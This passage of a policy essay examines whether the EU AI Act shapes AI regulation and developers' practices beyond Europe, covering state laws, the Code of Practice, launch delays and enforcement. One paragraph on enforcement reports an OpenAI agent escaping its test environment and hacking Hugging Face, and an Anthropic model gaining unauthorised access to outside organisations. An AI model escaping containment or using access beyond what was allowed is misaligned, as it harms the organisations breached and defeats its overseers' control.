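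The Colorado law never took effect. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a replacement that drops the high-risk framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law will apply from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. It covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job or a loan. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), organisations using this technology must notify people and, after an unfavourable decision, explain its role. People can also ask how to correct inaccurate personal data behind the decision.

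California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. They go further in generally requiring businesses to let people either opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. They are part of the state's GDPR-like consumer privacy law, so any European influence on them more likely came from the GDPR than from the AI Act. Colorado's replacement also looks more like privacy law than product safety law. Both states' rules now concentrate on what individuals can find out and challenge, so neither state is a good example of the side-effect that Almada and Radu feared.

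Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to want a national version once a state had passed a strict law. Colorado also shows how this route to federal legislation can fail early. The state abandoned its law before companies had to comply with it, and in the autumn of 2026 business groups were still pressing for changes to the rules under the narrower replacement.

The other forecasts have been only slightly more accurate. Almada judges that China has largely followed its own path, so it has not yet copied the EU as Siegmann and Anderljung thought it might. CEPA reports that Peru has two AI laws that echo the EU's, although analysts doubt that it can enforce them. Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have proposed mandatory risk assessments for providers, but Schwab and colleagues found that none had enacted them. Most of these countries fit the prediction that countries with less geopolitical power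 would be more likely to follow the EU, but most of the evidence comes from bills that have not been passed. Britain and Switzerland have not followed the EU despite their close trade with it. Britain prefers guidance for individual sectors, and Switzerland plans limited changes to existing laws to implement the Council of Europe convention.

### Why few governments have copied the Act

In an article for CEPA written before Colorado's repeal, Bologa found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, though Canada's bill had lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Bologa attributes the lack of interest partly to cost, because the EU requires companies to do much of the work before they launch a product, while Britain and Japan let them launch first and then monitor the results. Bologa somewhat overstates the difference by writing that start-ups must pay auditors.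 Most providers of high-risk systems can carry out the conformity assessment themselves, though they must still produce the documentation before they can sell anything.

Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin offers another explanation, which Bologa summarises. The Act combines product safety checks, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in what Pagallo calls a "patchwork". Even EU lawyers find it hard to follow, so a foreign government can't simply copy the text. Countries copied the GDPR despite its complexity, but the AI Act also depends on standards bodies, outside assessors and product safety authorities that many countries would have to create or expand. This helps explain why nobody has copied the whole Act, though not why governments have borrowed so few of its parts.

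Almada now expects the Act to have less influence than the GDPR, partly because many countries lack the legal and technical expertise to apply its rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A year earlier, in their 2024 article on the side-effect, Almada and Radu treated this shortage mainly as a reason some governments might rely on the EU's work. The shortage could lead to either response, but the later view fits the record better so far. It also makes the legislative form of the side-effect less worrying, because governments that find the Act too hard to copy won't bring its flaws into their own laws.

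Almada also expects active resistance. Companies may lobby against European rules if they find the rules burdensome or can limit compliance to Europe. Governments that want control over their own technology may avoid following the EU on principle. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports a related objection from critics who argue that European rules may not suit developing countries' social norms, economies or enforcement capacity.

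The EU's delays give governments another reason to wait. Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish copying a law because it has worked from copying it before anyone knows the results. The EU has postponed the main high-risk rules until December 2027, so for now governments can only copy them without knowing whether they work.

Laws can still come to resemble one another without much copying. Almada notes that the Act's definition of an AI system draws on one developed by the OECD. A country that uses similar wording may have taken it from the OECD, as the EU did.

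## Predictions for foundation models and what developers have done

Few governments have copied the Act, so its influence on foundation models outside Europe depends mostly on the companies that build them. The 2022 forecasts offer limited guidance because both studies appeared a few months before ChatGPT, when the Commission's proposal had no rules for foundation models.

### What the three studies predicted

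Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect was plausible for some foundation models from large companies. They described four routes by which a developer might end up meeting the Act's high-risk requirements:

- Legislators could impose duties on the developer directly.
- Customers could demand compliance in their contracts. A company that uses a language model to summarise job applicants' answers may have to document the model's training, and only the developer knows the details.
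- The developer could comply voluntarily to improve its reputation.
- The developer could sell high-risk products of its own.

The first route depended on the final law. Siegmann and Anderljung were thinking of rules like those in a French proposal of May 2022, which would have applied several high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. The proposal would have exempted developers that prohibited such uses, and OpenAI already barred customers from using GPT-3 to help decide who gets credit, a job or housing. Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies might relax these bans as the high-risk market grew. The forecast also depended on whether fine-tuning and output filters could make a model compliant. If they could, a customer could adapt the model for Europe and the developer could leave the original unchanged.

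Engler's Brookings paper makes no separate forecast for foundation models, but one can be inferred from his distinction between platforms and local software. A model that serves every customer from one set of trained parameters resembles LinkedIn's single worldwide network, so a change made in training for Europe would reach everyone. But Engler also thought code was much easier to vary than a production line, and the instructions, filters and apps around a model can differ by country. His reasoning suggests a strong effect on the model itself and a weaker one on the products around it.

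Almada and Radu, who studied the 2024 text, thought a Brussels Effect was more likely for models with systemic risk than for most other AI. The rules for these models were stricter than those elsewhere at the time. Providers also have few ways to avoid them, because the Commission or a preset threshold determines which models carry systemic risk. The provider of a hiring tool, by contrast, can sometimes declare that its tool is not high-risk.

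Almada and Radu also doubted that separate European versions would be profitable. Few companies can afford the data and computing power to build foundation models, and most smaller developers build on what those companies offer. A small firm cannot make a European version of a model it does not control, and even a large one may find it cheaper to comply everywhere. This argument is strongest for rules that affect training, but many of the Act's duties do not affect it.

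### What the Act requires of model developers

All providers of general-purpose models must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also write technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models, though open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from these two duties. According to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), the copyright policy must include a way to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining.

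The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Crum (2025) explains in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that providers of these models have extra duties. They must test the models, reduce the risks they find, track serious incidents and report them to regulators, and keep the models secure.

Providers can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts drafted the Code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025 and accepts as adequate. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers that do not sign must show compliance another way.

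Whether a duty spreads beyond Europe depends partly on what a developer has to change to meet it.

| What changes | Duties | Cost of limiting the change to Europe |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Respecting copyright opt-outs; safeguards trained into the model | High, because a second version requires more training |
| Company-wide processes | Evaluation, risk assessment, incident tracking, security | Often more than it would save, because one model serves every market |
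| EU paperwork | Technical documentation, information for customers, training-data summary, reports to regulators | Low |

Copyright opt-outs cause an early fork because they affect which works enter the training data. A developer that wanted to use the excluded works in its American model would have to train two models. It might have reason to, since American law has no equivalent opt-out and US courts have disagreed about whether training on copyrighted works is fair use. Safeguards are harder to classify because some change the model and others are only filters around it.

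Early forking matters less for company-wide processes because they rarely require separate versions. A developer that tests a model for European regulators has also tested the model it sells elsewhere, and it can't protect the model's parameters from theft only in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung add that a company that discovers a fault through its European risk management may feel obliged to fix it everywhere, especially if an American court could later ask why it did not. They also describe a speculative risk that companies would keep their versions separate so that a fault found in one did not count against the other.

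Siegmann and Anderljung expected documentation to spread beyond Europe, although it could easily stay there, because once it exists some customers elsewhere will want it and few will object. The training-data summary is public, so an American author can read it as easily as a European one. This benefits people abroad but does not change the model they use.

The final rules cover general-purpose models whatever their use but, unlike the French proposal, do not make the models themselves meet the high-risk requirements. The Act has therefore opened Siegmann and Anderljung's first route to a Brussels Effect, but with different duties. The routes through customers' contracts and developers' own high-risk products will remain hard to test until the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

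There is little sign yet that developers build models to comply with the Act by default. Digital Watch's *Aithos LARA reveals major AI compliance gaps under the EU AI Act* describes more than 3,000 tests of 12 leading models, in which completing a task could mean breaking the Act or the GDPR. The models' compliance rates ranged from 7% to 54%. The tests measured what a model does when it acts for a customer, so a developer could meet all its own duties even if its model often failed the tests.

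### Who signed the Code

Kroet (2025) reports that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also lists Anthropic and xAI, and reports that Meta declined to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which also names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among the Chinese companies that had not signed.

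Companies had practical reasons to sign the Code. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) promised signatories streamlined compliance, and Bertuzzi reports that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Google announced that it would sign in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, but said it remained concerned that the Act and the Code could slow the development and deployment of AI in Europe.

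A signature shows how a company plans to comply with European law, so it is not in itself evidence of a Brussels Effect. xAI's partial signature is more informative because the company signed the chapter closest to leading developers' existing practice but not the one on copyright, where European law differs most from American law.

Companies' privacy policies show even less influence. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that providers still used the GDPR's terminology, but only Mistral, a French company, explicitly mentioned the AI Act, in a supplementary document. This is weak evidence against a Brussels Effect, since most of the Act's duties for models have little to do with privacy policies.

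### Other explanations for developers' safety practices

Leading developers had safety frameworks before the Code existed. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. The frameworks describe which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what the company would do about them. They generally apply to a model wherever people use it, but the companies chose that scope before the Code required anything. Meta published its own framework in February 2025 but refused to sign the Code.

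American state law is another explanation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents from January 2026. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. A 2024 California law requires developers to publish information about their training data. An American developer that publishes a framework, reports an incident or describes its data may therefore be doing so to comply with state law.

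The Act's influence should be easier to detect where these laws do not overlap with it. California's frontier law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. If a smaller developer with a model between the two thresholds adopted the Code's safety measures worldwide, or a company respected European copyright opt-outs in the model it sells to Americans, California's law would be a poor explanation.

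The Act can also matter to a company that already meets its requirements, because a developer can abandon a voluntary framework when competition intensifies but can't drop a legal duty as easily. Congress may eventually add a national duty as well. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, describes a Senate bill from September 2026 that would create a federal AI Safety Board and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

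### Delays and withheld features

Developers can also delay a product's launch in Europe. This is a cheap way to differentiate between markets, because a company that launches elsewhere first may never need to build a second version.

The best evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by GovAI, which also published Siegmann and Anderljung's report. The researchers examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta's EU rate was about 26%. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases across the two markets mainly to regulation, above all data protection law. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any.

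We can infer little from that finding about the Act's effects once the Commission enforces it. The duties for new models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet punish anyone for breaking them. Figueiredo (2026) reports that the researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later. Still, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU between January and May 2026, when the duties already applied.

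Anthropic launched the web app for Claude 3 Opus 71 days later in the EU than in the United States, but European software developers could use the same model through its programming interface from the start. Anthropic delayed only the app, a product built on the model, which is where one would expect differences between countries based on Engler's reasoning.

Companies' explanations for withheld features are harder to assess. In May 2024, Google launched AI-written search summaries in the United States but not in Europe. CEPA reports that companies including Google, Apple and Meta have blamed such delays on the GDPR, the Digital Markets Act (the EU's competition rules for large platforms) and the AI Act. Many European policymakers suspect the companies want to make a political point.

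The AI Act has sometimes been blamed, on thin evidence, for delayed EU launches. OpenAI did not bring ChatGPT's Advanced Voice feature to the EU until October 2024. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) notes that the press pointed to the Act's ban on inferring emotions, although the ban covers only workplaces and education and did not apply until February 2025. When Meta delayed its AI upgrades in Europe in June 2024, it cited the GDPR.

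### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Stan (2026) also reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before the powers began.

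The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose models. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than 30 providers received requests. Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published a training-data summary. Some providers therefore seem to have ignored even the easy duty to publish a summary while the Commission could not enforce it.

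Two incidents that summer made the safety questions more urgent. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office asked both companies for more information because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

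Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, which may be partly because its duties apply to models on the EU market, while the OpenAI agent was still being tested. If the Commission persuaded OpenAI to contain its agents better, people outside Europe would benefit too, because a developer has little reason to run a separate, less secure test for other markets.

Crum had expected enforcement to be a slow exchange between regulators and companies unless AI caused a sudden crisis. The summer's incidents came close to one, but the Commission still began by asking questions. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". None of these accounts describes a fine or a recall. A recall would leave the model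 on sale outside the EU, so the threat can change a model worldwide only if its developer would rather fix it than lose the European market.

### Whether Europe's lack of leading developers matters

Some of the best evidence that the EU can influence AI developers despite having few of its own comes from a critic of the Act. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, reports that seven of the 12 developers with models likely to be above the EU's compute threshold are American and only one is European. American chatbots also receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic. Nagrath complains that American firms bear most of the cost of compliance, but they bear it because they have so many European customers, which is also what gives the EU its leverage.

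The fines add to that leverage because they depend on worldwide turnover. Nagrath compares Microsoft's revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year with the $13 billion a year it expected from AI. Nagrath cites the 7% maximum fine, which is for banned practices. The maximum for breaking the model rules is 3%, but even that would be about $8.5 billion for Microsoft, or roughly two-thirds of its expected AI revenue.

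Crum doubts that the market mechanism will work for AI as it did for the GDPR. Network effects keep users on internet platforms, whereas customers can switch AI models fairly easily. Providers can also tailor applications to each country, and efficient models such as DeepSeek's suggest that smaller developers can compete. Crum therefore expects a fragmented market in which regulators learn from one another and no single standard prevails.

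These doubts are more convincing for applications than for the most capable models. If only 12 developers have crossed the compute threshold, that part of the market is still concentrated, and a second training run remains expensive. But if complying worldwide makes a developer's model worse or more expensive, customers in Asia or Africa can easily switch to a Chinese rival that has hardly any European business and has not signed the Code. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to sell one version worldwide more often when their main rivals did the same, which Chinese developers may not do.

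In the 2025 paper *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Mok argues that governments have also changed the market. The United States and China now use subsidies and export controls to compete over AI, and many countries want models trained on their own languages and cultures. Mok thinks Europe's market remains attractive, but that its size alone has less influence over AI than it had over online shopping and social media.

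The EU's dependence on foreign developers also weakens its threat to exclude them. Nagrath cites a finding that more than 76% of German companies using AI rely on American models. If the Commission withdrew a leading model from the EU market, it would hurt those companies as well as the developer. A European alternative of similar quality would make the threat more credible.

American developers can also turn to their own government. Bertuzzi reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. Crum writes that such pressure, together with complaints from European companies and politicians, led the Commission to consider pausing the Act. The EU later postponed the high-risk rules but has so far kept the August 2026 date for enforcing the model rules, which matter most to the leading developers.

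A foreign government can also cut off the supply of models. GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its publicly available Fable model and a version of Mythos that it had offered to selected organisations. The researchers suggest that American national security concerns may now limit European access to the most advanced models more than regulation does. The EU can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, but they have no effect if the developer's government bars the sale.
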